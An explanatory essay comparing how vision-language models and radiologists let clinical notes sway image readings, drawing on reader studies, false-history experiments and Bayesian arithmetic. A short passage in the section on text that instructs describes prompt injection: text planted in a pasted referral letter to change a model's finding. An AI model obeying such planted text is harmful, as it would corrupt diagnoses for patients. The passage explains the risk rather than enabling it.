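# When Text Overrides the Image: Vision-Language Models and Radiologists Compared

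## When words should change what an image is taken to show

A vision-language model is a computer model that takes images and text together and answers in text. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, also use both. Along with the scan, they have a clinical history, which is whatever they learn about the patient before or while reading the scan, such as symptoms, a suspected diagnosis or earlier findings. The scan and the history sometimes disagree. For example, a chest X-ray may show clear lungs even though someone has written "pneumonia" on the note that came with it.

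Researchers have deliberately given both models and radiologists text that conflicts with the image. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, for instance, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models chest X-rays together with text from patients who had the opposite diagnosis. A reader can be right to move towards the text, because doctors' notes help with diagnosis and a clear X-ray does not rule out pneumonia. An experiment therefore counts as evidence of a fault only if we have some account of how far the text should move the reader.

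### How each reader gets the words

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it turns into lists of numbers. To make it accept images, developers add a second network, called a vision encoder, and convert its output into lists of numbers of the same kind. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on writing medical reports automatically, calls these lists "visual words". They usually come before the text tokens, and the language model processes them all as one sequence.

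*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 takes in images at 896 by 896 pixels. Its encoder cuts each image into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, or about 2.5 centimetres across on a film 40 centimetres wide.

In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models, the image vectors likewise enter the language model's context like any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). But the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that a vision-language model learns to predict only text tokens, not image tokens. Nothing in this arrangement marks the X-ray as what the model should interpret and the note as background, so how much each one counts depends on what the model learned in training.

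Radiologists get a patient's history mostly from the request form. According to Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, it can include the current problem, past illnesses, medications, the suspected diagnosis and the question the referring doctor wants answered. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, asks for pertinent signs and symptoms in every request and adds that a specific question can help. The Canadian Association of Radiologists, in its *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), supports radiologists who insist on clinical data each time.

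Digital archives have reduced conversation between radiologists and the doctors who order scans, so radiologists rely more on the written request. *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?* notes that this request often lacks enough information. In one experiment that Castillo and colleagues review, four readers went through 315 MRI and CT examinations, first with the original request and then with the fuller notes from the patient's record. An incomplete or inaccurate request could have affected the interpretation of 135 examinations (43%).

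Radiologists have some control over when they read a patient's history. The University of Washington (1996) reported that researchers who had studied mammogram reading suspected many radiologists read the history first. The researchers recommended looking at the film and forming a preliminary conclusion before reading the history. A model that gets the image and note in a single prompt has no such stage unless the user first asks about the image alone.

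### What a reading is worth

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. The false-positive rate, the share of healthy cases that the reader wrongly calls diseased, is one minus the specificity. These measures describe the reader. Estimating how likely a particular patient is to have a finding also requires the prior probability, which is how likely the finding is before anyone examines the image. A clinical history should influence the reading mainly by changing this prior probability.

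Suppose, for illustration, that a reader, human or machine, has a sensitivity for pneumonia of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. A positive reading is eight times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without it (0.80 / 0.10), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 8. A negative reading multiplies the odds by about 0.22 (0.20 / 0.90).

Suppose that 5% of patients have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have it, and the reader flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 who do not have it. So 40 of the 135 flagged patients are ill (about 30%), as are 10 of the 865 the reader calls clear (about 1%). Now suppose that another 1,000 patients have more worrying histories, and half of them have pneumonia. The reader flags 400 who are ill and 50 who are not, so about 89% of the flagged patients are ill. Of the 550 the reader calls clear, 100 are ill (about 18%).

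| Prior probability | After a positive reading | After a negative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 30% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 89% | about 18% |

The same reading of the same image can warrant different conclusions. A doctor can send the patient with the 1% risk home and order more tests for the patient with the 18% risk without being inconsistent.

For the note in the opening case to raise the prior from 5% to 50%, the word "pneumonia" would have to appear 19 times as often in the notes of patients who have it as in the notes of patients who don't. To outweigh the clear reading and make pneumonia more likely than not, it would have to appear about 86 times as often. A note attached to the wrong patient is equally likely to turn up in either group, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

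The multiplication works only if the reading comes from the image alone. A radiologist who takes a faint shadow for an infiltrate because of the note, and then cites the note as a further reason for diagnosing pneumonia, has counted the note twice. The referring doctor who gets the report may well count it a third time.

### When deference is an error

A changed answer is therefore not an error by itself, but it is one when the model or radiologist gives the text more weight than its reliability warrants, or lets it change the description of what is visible and not only the diagnosis.

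Radiology reporting already separates what is visible in an image from the diagnosis. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* describes reporting as two steps: the radiologist identifies the findings, then combines them with the clinical context into an impression, or conclusion. The American College of Radiology's suggested report format lists clinical information, findings and impression separately.

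Onder, Yarasir and colleagues (2021), in *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*, describe a case where the patient's history affected how a radiologist interpreted a scan. A 13-year-old boy who had been feeding pigeons came in short of breath, and a CT scan showed nodules in his lungs. One radiologist concluded from the history and antibody tests that he had an allergic inflammation of the lungs. Another thought a rare disease of the lung's veins was more likely, because of other signs on the same scan. The report included both possibilities. Onder and colleagues class this as a discrepancy, meaning a difference of opinion that each side can justify, rather than an error.

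Doctors ordered a CT scan for a 77-year-old woman to look for kidney stones, and the radiologist reported it as normal apart from a shrunken kidney. The scan also showed a fluid collection, bubbles of free air and inflamed fat beside the colon, where she turned out to have a perforated cancer. This is an example of framing, in which the wording of the request unduly influences the reading. Nothing in the woman's history was false, so accurate text can still distort a reading. A related bias is anchoring, in which the reader fixes on an early impression and discounts later information that conflicts with it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) defines both biases this way.

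Clinical history can also help radiologists see what is in an image, for example by sending them back to a corner of the film they had skipped. So a change in the reported findings is only a reason for suspicion. *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (2013) shows how hard such changes are to judge. Six radiologists read 100 chest X-rays of children without any history, then read them again with it six months later. On average, each radiologist changed their mind on 10 films about whether there was an alveolar infiltrate, a shadow that suggests bacterial pneumonia. With the history, three seemed more likely to report one and two less likely. On one film, of a boy with a cough and crackling sounds at the base of the left lung, five of the six changed their answer, four towards an infiltrate and one away from it. Because an infiltrate is a finding, these are changes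 in what the radiologists said was visible. But the study had no independent check, such as a biopsy, on which reading was right, and some answers would probably have changed on a second reading six months later even without the history.

Whether the text got too much weight is harder still to establish, because a gullible reader and a well-informed one may both go along with it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, try to pull the two apart. They built 2,765 examples, none of them medical, in which a passage and an image supported different answers to a question. They then degraded the evidence, blurring the image or replacing words in the passage at random. For each of four small open models they measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other with the passage alone, with the image alone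 and with neither, and used those measurements to predict its preference when it had both:

log-odds with both = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior log-odds

A calibrated reader would give visual and textual evidence a weight of one each. Fixing both weights at one explained 48% of the variation in Qwen3.5-4B's preferences, while letting them differ explained 80%, so the model departed from calibrated weighting. Barua and colleagues still conclude that what earlier work called "blind faith in text" comes largely from stronger evidence in the text. On their account, a model can follow the text even while giving more weight to visual evidence.

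This separation is useful but less conclusive than it seems, because "text evidence" here means the model's own confidence after reading the passage alone. If a model accepts a false note without question, the formula gives strong evidence and no bias, even though the note deserved little weight. A hospital needs to know how often that kind of note is right.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares models with an ideal observer, which weights each source exactly by its reliability. In experiments, six vision-language models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11 to 82% as steeply as the ideal observer would. Many answers copied the text.

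In a text override, a reader who was right from the image alone changes to the wrong answer that the text suggests. Even a clear override does not prove bad judgement in a single case, because someone who trusts notes that are right nineteen times in twenty will sometimes be wrong on the twentieth. A test made up only of false notes would also reward a model for ignoring notes altogether. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) addresses this by pairing the same X-ray with reliable context in one condition and misleading context in another. A model that uses only the image may give the same answer in both conditions, but it shows no ability to use a good note.

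### Text that informs, misinforms or instructs

So far, the note has been a true or false claim about the patient. Text can also be an instruction to the reader, which calls for a different response.

A history of "fever and cough for three days" affects the prior probability of disease, so a reader who ignores it discards evidence. But the statement "last week's X-ray showed pneumonia" is false if that X-ray belonged to another patient. Such errors need not be deliberate. Lee and colleagues point out that context can be stale, mismatched to the patient, badly summarised or taken from a preliminary draft. Because a false statement looks just like a true one, the reader can only weigh it by the reliability of its source and check it against the image.

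"Report this study as pneumonia" is an instruction, not evidence about the lungs. Whether to follow it depends on whether the writer has the authority to give it. A referring doctor may ask a radiologist to rule out pneumonia, and a user may ask a model to do the same, but neither is entitled to dictate the finding. Prompt injection goes further, because someone other than the user plants text in a model's input to change what the model does or concludes.

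Real notes mix these functions. "Suspected pneumonia, please confirm" conveys a doctor's opinion, which is some evidence, but it also pressures the reader to agree. A radiologist who saw an order to report pneumonia on a request form, with no reason given, would presumably call the ward. A model receives that order as tokens, just as it receives the descriptions of fever and cough. Software can label which part of the input came from the user, but if the user pastes in a whole referral letter, a line planted in it gets the same label as the rest.

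## Radiologists given suggestive or false clinical histories

To measure how a clinical history affects a reading, researchers keep the images fixed and change the history. Usually a few radiologists read a set of films, wait weeks or months in the hope of forgetting them, and then read them again with different information. Sixteen of the 20 studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed used roughly this design. A difference between the two readings may come from the changed information or from simple inconsistency, because radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings.

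### Seven chest films

In 1981, Doubilet and Herman gave a group of readers seven chest X-rays containing eight subtle but unambiguous abnormalities. The readers viewed the films once with histories unrelated to the abnormalities and once with histories that suggested them. According to Castillo and colleagues, the readers found 38% of the abnormalities with the unrelated histories and 84% with the suggestive ones. They also reported nine abnormalities that were not there, all of which the history had suggested.

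Sensitivity more than doubled, but the effect on specificity is hard to quantify. The seven films contained eight abnormalities, so few if any came from healthy patients, and the nine false positives are hard to interpret without knowing how many chances there were to make one. Doubilet and Herman concluded only that specificity seemed to fall.

The history could produce the extra findings in two ways. It could guide the radiologist's search, suggesting where to look or what to look for, so that they notice a shadow they would otherwise have missed. Or it could shift their threshold, so that they see the same faint shadow with or without the history but need less convincing to call it disease when the history is worrying.

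The nine false positives seem to reflect a lower threshold, since a radiologist who accepts fainter evidence will accept some that means nothing. But repeated searching could also produce them, because a radiologist who looks at the same patch of normal lung three times has three chances to find something odd in it.

If the history has raised the prior probability of a disease, a radiologist can reasonably use a lower threshold to diagnose it. But if the radiologist also uses a lower threshold when listing findings, the referring doctor may count the history twice, once directly and once through the findings.

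### Signs on the films of healthy children

Doubilet and Herman's figures do not separate what the readers saw from what they concluded. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), at McMaster University in Canada, tried to separate the two in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*. They asked readers to report both, and gave doubtful films false histories as often as true ones. They chose bronchiolitis, a viral inflammation of the small airways in very young children. It has five signs on a chest film, including over-inflated lungs and thickened airway walls, and other diseases can cause every one of them.

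Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, seem to describe the same experiment as the earlier paper, but for an audience of radiologists. The designs match and all three also wrote the earlier paper, so it is safer to count the two papers as one piece of evidence.

The set had 50 films, half from children discharged from a hospital with a diagnosis of bronchiolitis and half from children without the disease. Castillo and colleagues list all the films as equivocal, but only 26 were, 14 of them normal and 12 from sick children. The other 24 were clear cases and always carried a true history, because an obviously diseased chest labelled "well child" would have revealed that some histories were false. The first seven films in the pile were all clear cases for the same reason.

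Each of the 26 doubtful films came with one of two short histories, either "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (fast breathing) or "preoperative screen in a well child". Of the four expert pediatric radiologists, two saw each doubtful film with the first history and two with the second. They marked each of the five signs as present, equivocal or absent, then rated how likely bronchiolitis was.

On the doubtful normal films, the experts reported any given sign 14% of the time with the well-child history and 28% of the time with the bronchiolitis history. On the doubtful films of sick children, the history made almost no difference (34% and 32%). The history also shifted their diagnostic ratings by between half a point and one point on a six-point scale. Babcook and colleagues concluded that the history changes how radiologists interpret features, "to the extent that features apparently are seen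 even on normal radiographs".

That may be too strong, because the doubling from 14% to 28% doesn't show which history caused the difference. Three experts had read the same films in an earlier experiment with no history. A comparison with those readings suggested that the difference came mainly from the well-child history, which reduced the number of signs reported. Norman and colleagues found no evidence that a history of bronchiolitis added false signs compared with having no history.

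The comparison is rough because only two of the four experts took part in both experiments and the statistical test did not include the no-history readings. There is also reason to expect such a result with these films, because half came from children with bronchiolitis and the form listed only signs of bronchiolitis. The readers therefore probably had it in mind regardless of the note. In routine work, where a film could show anything, a note suggesting bronchiolitis might influence readers more.

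The contrast between normal and abnormal films is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. It was statistically significant when Norman and colleagues analysed the signs one by one, but not when they counted signs per film. By that count, readers also reported slightly more signs on the sick children's films when given the bronchiolitis history (1.79 against 1.50), a difference that chance could explain. When Norman and colleagues excluded signs that readers had marked as equivocal, the overall effect of history became marginal (p = 0.09).

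The experts' ratings did not reliably separate the doubtful films of sick children from those of healthy ones. When the image provides so little information, relying on the history is sensible, provided that histories are usually true. Norman and colleagues saw no reason to call the history's influence improper, because radiologists normally receive valid histories.

In the experiment without histories, which may be the most telling part of the work, three leading children's radiologists read the 50 films twice, a week apart, and only had to tick signs. In half of the repeat readings, they changed their minds about three or more of the five signs. Four signs changed in 25 of the repeat readings, and in 20 of those all four changed in the same direction, either towards disease or towards health. If the readers had judged each sign independently, this would be expected about three times.

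Each reader seems to have judged the child sick or well overall and interpreted doubtful signs to fit that judgment, even though nobody had told them anything about the child or asked for a diagnosis. A clinical history is another source of such judgments. Interpreting signs this way is not always bad practice, since a heart can look enlarged only because the child was lying at an angle, and a good radiologist allows for that. But it means that five signs reported by one reader are not independent evidence.

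Experience did little to reduce the influence of the histories. Four first-year trainees, with about eight months of radiology experience, went through the same procedure and were swayed about as much as the experts were, although the experts did better on the clear films.

An experiment with dentists offers a clearer case, because the apparent fracture was an illusion. Where a light area meets a dark one, people see a thin line along the edge that isn't there, called a Mach band. On a dental X-ray, it can look like a crack in the root of a tooth. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* (Alexander, Yazdanie and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which dental students often mistook this line for a fracture. Dentists with at least three years of practice tended to make that mistake only when the patient's history gave them a reason to suspect a fracture, such as a sports injury.

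### When the request was wrong

The McMaster histories were short and invented. In 2000, Leslie, Jones and Goddard used the real requests that came with 50 CT scans. Three radiologists shared the work, with two reporting each scan, for a total of 100 reports. They first wrote each report knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and could revise it after reading the request.

The two radiologists changed 19 of the 100 reports, or 19%. Castillo and colleagues give this figure in their table but incorrectly put the share at 38% in their text. Dividing the 19 changed reports by the 50 scans gives 38%, but that would be the share of scans affected only if they never both changed their reports on the same scan.

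The accuracy results come from even fewer cases. Reports became more accurate in ten cases, which the review gives as 67%, so the comparison must cover about 15. In five cases the request contained wrong information, and three of those reports became less accurate. This is the most realistic test of false text in the older literature because the hospital itself made the mistakes. But with only five cases, one different outcome would have meant that most reports did not become less accurate.

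A team led by Joann Elmore planted false histories in a mammogram experiment described by the University of Washington. Ten radiologists read the films of the same 100 women twice, five months apart, once with the full history and once with only the woman's age. The team called a history "alerting" if the woman had noticed something wrong, such as a lump, or had breast cancer in the family. Alerting histories led the radiologists to recommend more follow-up tests for women without cancer, while non-alerting histories falsely reassured them about women who had it.

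The radiologists then saw five of the cases a third time, with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten changed their earlier diagnosis, but only one of the ten changed a recommendation about a biopsy, the decision with the most immediate consequences for the patient. Some of the four would presumably have changed their diagnosis on a third reading anyway, so the effect of the false history was probably smaller than four in ten.

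*Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation* (Zhianpour and Janghorbani, 2003) seems to have the best numbers on false histories. Three radiologists in Iran read 100 brain scans with no history, then with the true history, then with a false one, with at least a month between readings. The paper reports that 29% of readings became more accurate with the true history and 24% became less accurate with the false one.

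Those percentages do not seem to measure accuracy. The number of "correct" readings without a history, 180 out of 300, is the same as the number that never changed across the three rounds. The other totals match if one adds every reading that changed after the true history and subtracts every reading that changed after the false one, which assumes that true histories can only help and false ones can only harm. The totals also contradict this reading of the data, because if the 180 correct readings never changed, at least 180 should have been correct in the false-history round, but the paper reports 108.

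Only a count of changed readings survives. Compared with the first round, 87 readings changed with the true history and 72 with the false one. Nobody read the scans twice without a history, so it is impossible to tell how many of these changes were ordinary inconsistency.

Older evidence indicates that radiologists can disregard a wrong suggestion. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986) gave readers a possible diagnosis with each film. A correct suggestion helped them find the abnormality. When the suggestion was plausible but wrong, they made very few false-positive reports and reported the real abnormalities as accurately as they did with no suggestion.

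Castillo and colleagues excluded this experiment from their review. They scored its quality at two out of nine because they found cause and effect unclear and the measurements unreliable. The low score is a reason for caution, but the studies they included had a median score of only four, and one of them, Babcook's, scored three.

The two results may not conflict. The McMaster effect appeared on films chosen because they were doubtful, and with a disease whose signs are hard to tell from normal anatomy, whereas Berbaum and colleagues used a range of abnormalities that radiologists commonly see. A wrong suggestion is easier to reject when the suggested abnormality would be obvious on the film than when it is something like slight thickening of an airway wall, which is hard to rule out.

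### History before the film or after it

The false positives and the extra signs don't show whether a history changes how readers search the image or their threshold for reporting a finding. Berbaum and colleagues ran a better test in 1994. Nine readers each read 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children three times, with four months between readings. They received the clinical history before viewing the film in one condition, after viewing it in another, and in the third received only the child's age and sex.

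| When the readers got the history | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before viewing the film | 0.745 |
| After viewing the film | 0.693 |
| Not at all | 0.675 |

Accuracy here is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal film as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. Getting the history first had a statistically significant advantage over both other conditions, but the small gain from getting it afterwards (0.018) was not significant.

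The area under the ROC curve suits this question because it does not change when only the reader's threshold shifts. A reader who becomes more willing to call every film abnormal rates them all higher, but the order of the ratings stays the same, and the area depends only on that order.

A true history can still raise the score without helping anyone see more in the film. Sick children's films tend to arrive with worrying histories, so a reader could improve the ranking by adding a point for each worrying history, without looking at the film. A radiologist who gets the history after reading the film can still add that point, but can no longer use the history while looking. If the benefit came from adding the history to the verdict, it should have been about as large when the history came after the reading as when it came before. Most of it disappeared when the history came after, which suggests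 that the history helped by changing how the readers examined the film.

That is good evidence against a pure threshold account, but it does not prove that the history guided the readers' eyes. Readers in the late condition may have undervalued the history because they were anchored on their first answer, which has nothing to do with vision. The small gain of 0.018 could also be real, even though it was not statistically significant with nine readers.

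A clinical history could change how radiologists examine a film in more than one way. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to classify missed lesions by tracking the reader's gaze. In a search error, the eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they land on it, but for less than the half second to a second a reader needs to take in its features. In a decision error, the reader looks for long enough but dismisses the lesion. A history that guides search should mostly prevent search errors, while one that lowers the reader's threshold for calling something abnormal should mostly prevent decision errors. The accuracy scores from 1994 don't distinguish between these types of error.

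If history guides search, telling radiologists where to look should help, but experiments have had mixed results. In 1988, Berbaum's group found that seven readers judged 40 limb X-rays more accurately when the history named the injured spot. Norman and colleagues note that the readers found more fractures without reporting more false ones, which a lower threshold for reporting fractures would not produce on its own. But von Kummer and colleagues found no significant difference when they told six readers of brain scans which side of the patient's body was weak, a clue to which half of the brain was affected.

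In another 1988 experiment, Berbaum's group found that a tentative diagnosis helped readers detect complex lesions but not simple nodules, which are small lumps in the lung. The search explanation does not easily account for this result, because nodules are easy to overlook and a hint should be especially useful for finding them. Norman and colleagues suggest that such hints may help radiologists combine several signs into a diagnosis, which a nodule does not require. On that view, part of the history's effect comes after readers have looked at a lesion but before they have reached a conclusion about it.

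The 1994 experiment also used only appropriate histories. If a true history works by shaping what the radiologist looks for, a false one could do more harm when given before the film than after it, but Berbaum and his co-workers did not test that. Elmore's team, worried about misleading histories, wanted radiologists to form an impression of the film before reading the history, and Zhianpour and Janghorbani recommended the same. But the 1994 result suggests that radiologists who do this lose most of the benefit of a good history, unless perhaps they then re-examine the film properly.

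All of these experiments are small, and the newest that planted false histories is more than twenty years old.

| Experiment | Images | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Doubilet and Herman, 1981 | 7 chest X-rays | several |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 1986 | 43 chest X-rays | 6 |
| Norman and colleagues, 1992 | 50 chest X-rays of young children, 26 of them doubtful | 4 experts, then 4 trainees |
| Berbaum, 1994 | 64 X-rays of children | 9 |
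| Elmore, 1997 | mammograms of 100 women, 5 shown again with a false history | 10 |
| Leslie, 2000 | 50 CT scans | 3 |
| Zhianpour and Janghorbani, 2003 | 100 brain CT scans | 3 |

With so few readers, one unusually suggestible radiologist can change the average a lot. Norman and colleagues ran their main test across films, not readers, so their result generalizes more safely to other doubtful films than to other radiologists. Most of these readers had a sheet of film and a line or two of text, while a radiologist today may have the patient's whole electronic record. We cannot tell from these experiments whether access to that record makes a single false line more or less dangerous.

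### Expecting to find something

Radiologists can also be swayed by expectations that have little to do with the individual patient. Castillo and colleagues discuss two studies of this by Littlefair and colleagues, which were not included in Castillo's review. In one, radiologists who expected more disease in the set of images were more likely to call a normal image abnormal. Castillo and colleagues add that the conditions were extreme and may not reflect ordinary practice.

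In the other study, 12 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 40 chest images, half of them abnormal. In the first reading, the history for every image was a cough lasting more than three weeks. Two weeks later, they read the same images without knowing that the set was unchanged. This time they were told that the images had originally been judged normal, and they knew the outcome in advance. The concern was overcalling, or reporting disease that is not there, but Castillo and colleagues also infer from the study that very specific information can help radiologists mark lesions in the right place. This is consistent with better search, but it could also reflect a lower threshold for reporting lesions, because radiologists who mark more spots will also mark more real lesions.

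The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Littlefair's group found that a higher expectation of disease led to more false positives, but Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which it did not. They also report that radiologists spend longer on each image when they expect many abnormalities, as with the chest X-rays of known smokers, and miss more abnormalities when these are rare. The longer viewing times suggest that expectation changes how radiologists look at an image, not only how much evidence they need to call it abnormal.

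In the best-known experiment on what radiologists overlook, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a 5-millimetre nodule, into the last case. According to Alexander and colleagues, 20 of the 24 did not notice it. Radiologists can miss such an object even while looking directly at it, so the misses were not simply failures to search the right part of the scan.

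The gorilla study shows how attention to a task, rather than text, affects what radiologists notice, though people sometimes cite it as proof that radiologists see what they are told to see. The radiologists were given no false history or note pointing to a wrong answer. The closest parallel in practice is a narrow request, like the question about kidney stones in the case of the woman with a perforated bowel cancer. Even that comparison is loose, because radiologists train for years to notice free air in the abdomen and have no reason to look for gorillas.

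## Whether clinical history makes radiologists more accurate overall

Experiments with false clinical histories cannot show whether histories make radiologists more accurate overall, because most histories are true and the benefit from those might easily outweigh the harm from false ones. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, looked for every experiment up to the end of 2003 in which the same readers read tests both with and without clinical information, under otherwise identical conditions. They accepted only articles that reported sensitivity and specificity or ROC curves, which excluded studies that merely counted changed reports.

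In the sixteen articles that qualified, readers were more accurate overall with clinical information, and it never made them significantly less accurate. In some experiments they caught more disease without raising more false alarms. But the gain was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' actual information than in the six that used invented, plausible information. The smaller gain is probably closer to what happens in practice, because real requests are often vague or incomplete, while an experimenter can write a history that fits the film.

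Castillo and colleagues reached the same general conclusion from 20 studies, 16 of them on accuracy. The studies differed too much to combine statistically, and their median quality score was four out of nine. The review offers limited independent confirmation, because 13 of the 16 accuracy studies date from the period that Loy and Irwig had already searched. Of the three newer studies, two estimated how much extra information mattered, or could have mattered, to the interpretation, and only one scored the readings as right or wrong.

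Castillo's review also slightly overstates the case for clinical history. Its text lists Babcook's bronchiolitis experiment among those that found a significant improvement, but its table records more false positives and slightly lower overall performance for that experiment.

Kehn Yapp of the University of Sydney and co-workers later found more mixed results, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* Of the 22 studies they examined, 15 showed better performance with a history, six showed no significant change and one showed worse performance. In two studies, the history helped radiologists mark abnormalities in the right place but made no difference overall. Yapp's group suggested that anchoring on the history might explain why the question has stayed in dispute since the 1960s. One weakness of this kind of tally is that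 it counts small and large studies equally, even though a small study can easily miss a modest benefit.

### Where radiologists gained and where they did not

In 1992, Song, Song and colleagues, in *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*, had six trainee radiologists and two qualified ones read the X-rays of 109 patients, about half of them normal. Castillo and colleagues report that the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 without a history to 0.84 with one. The gain is large, but every reader saw the films without the history first and with it a month later, so anything they learned from the first round would be counted as a benefit of the history. *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* describes Loy and Irwig's remedy, a balanced design in which readers get the history for only half of the films in each session.

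Rickett, Finlay and Jagger, also in 1992, tested a narrower kind of information. Seven readers looked for subtle fractures and dislocations on 50 X-rays of injured limbs, once with a simple label such as "injured hand" and once with the exact location of the symptoms. Correct readings rose from 253 out of 350 (72%) to 281 (80%), and six of the seven readers improved. In 2014, Sarwar's team added a drawing marking the painful spot to the written history for 226 foot X-rays. Sensitivity rose from 67% to 73%, specificity barely changed (93% and 94%), and readers were about three seconds faster per film.

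A more recent experiment suggests that history still helps with modern CT. Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, had three radiologists read scans from 64 patients with cancer and 20 without. At least three months later, the radiologists reread the scans with the information from the original request, except any suspected diagnosis. Accuracy in detecting the primary tumour rose from 77% to 87%. The trainee, with one year of experience, improved from 70% to 86%, while the two senior radiologists made smaller gains that chance could explain.

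The improvement was uneven across cancers. Readers found 63% of lung cancers without the history and 89% with it, but their detection of liver cancer fell from 74% to 70%. For cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, the changes in accuracy were small and not significant. In Schön's experiment, as in Song's, the reading with the history always came second.

Gains in breast imaging have been smaller. Houssami, Irwig and colleagues (2004), in *The influence of clinical information on the accuracy of diagnostic mammography*, had two radiologists read the mammograms of 480 women with breast symptoms, half of whom had cancer. When the radiologists learned the type and site of the symptoms, the area under the curve rose by about 2%. One found 75.8% of the cancers instead of 71.3%, while the other's improvement was not significant.

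Two experiments found no benefit. In 1990, Cooperstein's team had five readers interpret 247 chest X-rays with and without a history. The history made no significant difference to their performance for collapsed lung, lung nodules or disease of the lung's supporting tissue, and reading with it took an average of 6.5 seconds longer. Castillo and colleagues point out that Cooperstein's criteria for the history's content were general enough to apply to any examination. Knowing that a patient has a cough may not help much in finding a nodule, because a cough doesn't show the reader exactly where to look, as pain in a particular toe would.

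The other null result, from von Kummer's 1996 experiment with 45 brain scans, is weaker evidence. The readers already knew that all the scans came from stroke patients, so learning which side of the patient's body was weak added only a little to what they knew. They also read the scans with and without this information only half an hour apart, so they could have remembered their first answers and been less likely to change them.

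### When the comparison is between different patients

Castillo and colleagues also cite *Influence of availability of clinical history on detection of early stroke* (Mullins, Lev and colleagues, 2002) as evidence that history improves sensitivity. The study compared the reports on 561 CT scans and 409 MRI scans with the patients' final diagnoses at discharge. On CT, radiologists detected 52% of strokes when the request mentioned signs of stroke and 38% when it didn't.

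The 52% and the 38% come from different patients, because nobody read the same scan both with and without a mention of stroke on the request. What the referring doctor wrote determined which group a patient was in. A doctor is more likely to mention stroke when a patient suddenly cannot move an arm than when a patient is vaguely confused, and the first patient's stroke may well be larger and easier to see. Radiologists might therefore have done better with the patients whose requests mentioned stroke even without reading the requests.

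The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about five in six patients in each group had had a stroke. Stroke was therefore similarly common in both groups, but the strokes may have been easier to see in one group than in the other. Few patients had not had a stroke, so the apparent difference in specificity (96% against 89%) could easily be chance.

On MRI, which shows early strokes much better, radiologists detected about 95% in both groups. This fits the idea that a history matters most when the image is hard to read. It fits equally well with the other explanation, that the strokes differed in size between the groups, because size would have little effect on detection if the scan showed nearly every stroke.

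### Agreement is not accuracy

The experiment on children's chest films avoids the problem of different patients, but it measures how much radiologists agree, not how often they are right. *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Histories made no significant difference to the six radiologists' agreement on most signs, including alveolar infiltrates. The exception was air bronchograms (air-filled airways that stand out against clouded lung), for which kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

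Even that improvement is ambiguous, since six people who have read the same note will tend to agree more whether or not the note is right. The histories also affected the radiologists to different degrees, with each changing their mind about an infiltrate on between 6 and 19 films out of 100. Test and his co-authors suggest that some radiologists use a history to support a possible finding and others use it to challenge one. If so, an average across readers can look stable while individual patients get different reports.

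Test's group deliberately measured agreement because only an invasive test, such as a lung biopsy, can show whether a reading of pneumonia is correct. They criticize earlier experiments for scoring radiologists against the final report in the patient's record or against the colleagues who chose the films. The radiologist who wrote the report presumably had the patient's history. Readers with the same history would therefore tend to match the report more closely, including where it was wrong, and the experimenters would count the match as greater accuracy. Schön's results are less open to this objection because the team checked the tumours against pathology reports and later scans.

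### Counting the history twice

According to Health Imaging, Yapp's group explained the gains by saying that the history sets a prior probability, which the image then updates. But if that is all that happens, the referring doctor, who already knows the history, could have added everything the radiologist contributed.

Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues (2006), in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, argue that the usual comparison can therefore give the opposite of the correct answer. Prior information may lead radiologists to read too much or too little into an image, and to combine it poorly with what they see. Their measured accuracy can still rise, because it includes what the history alone would have revealed.

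Another danger is that the treating doctor will count the history again after the radiologist has already included it in the report. In the earlier illustration, a worrying history raised the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 19, and a positive reading of the film then raised the probability to 89%. If the radiologist reports 89% and the doctor thinks it is based on the film alone, the doctor may apply the history again, multiply the odds by another 19 and arrive at 99%.

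| Reading of the film | History counted once | History counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89% | 99% |
| Negative | 18% | 81% |

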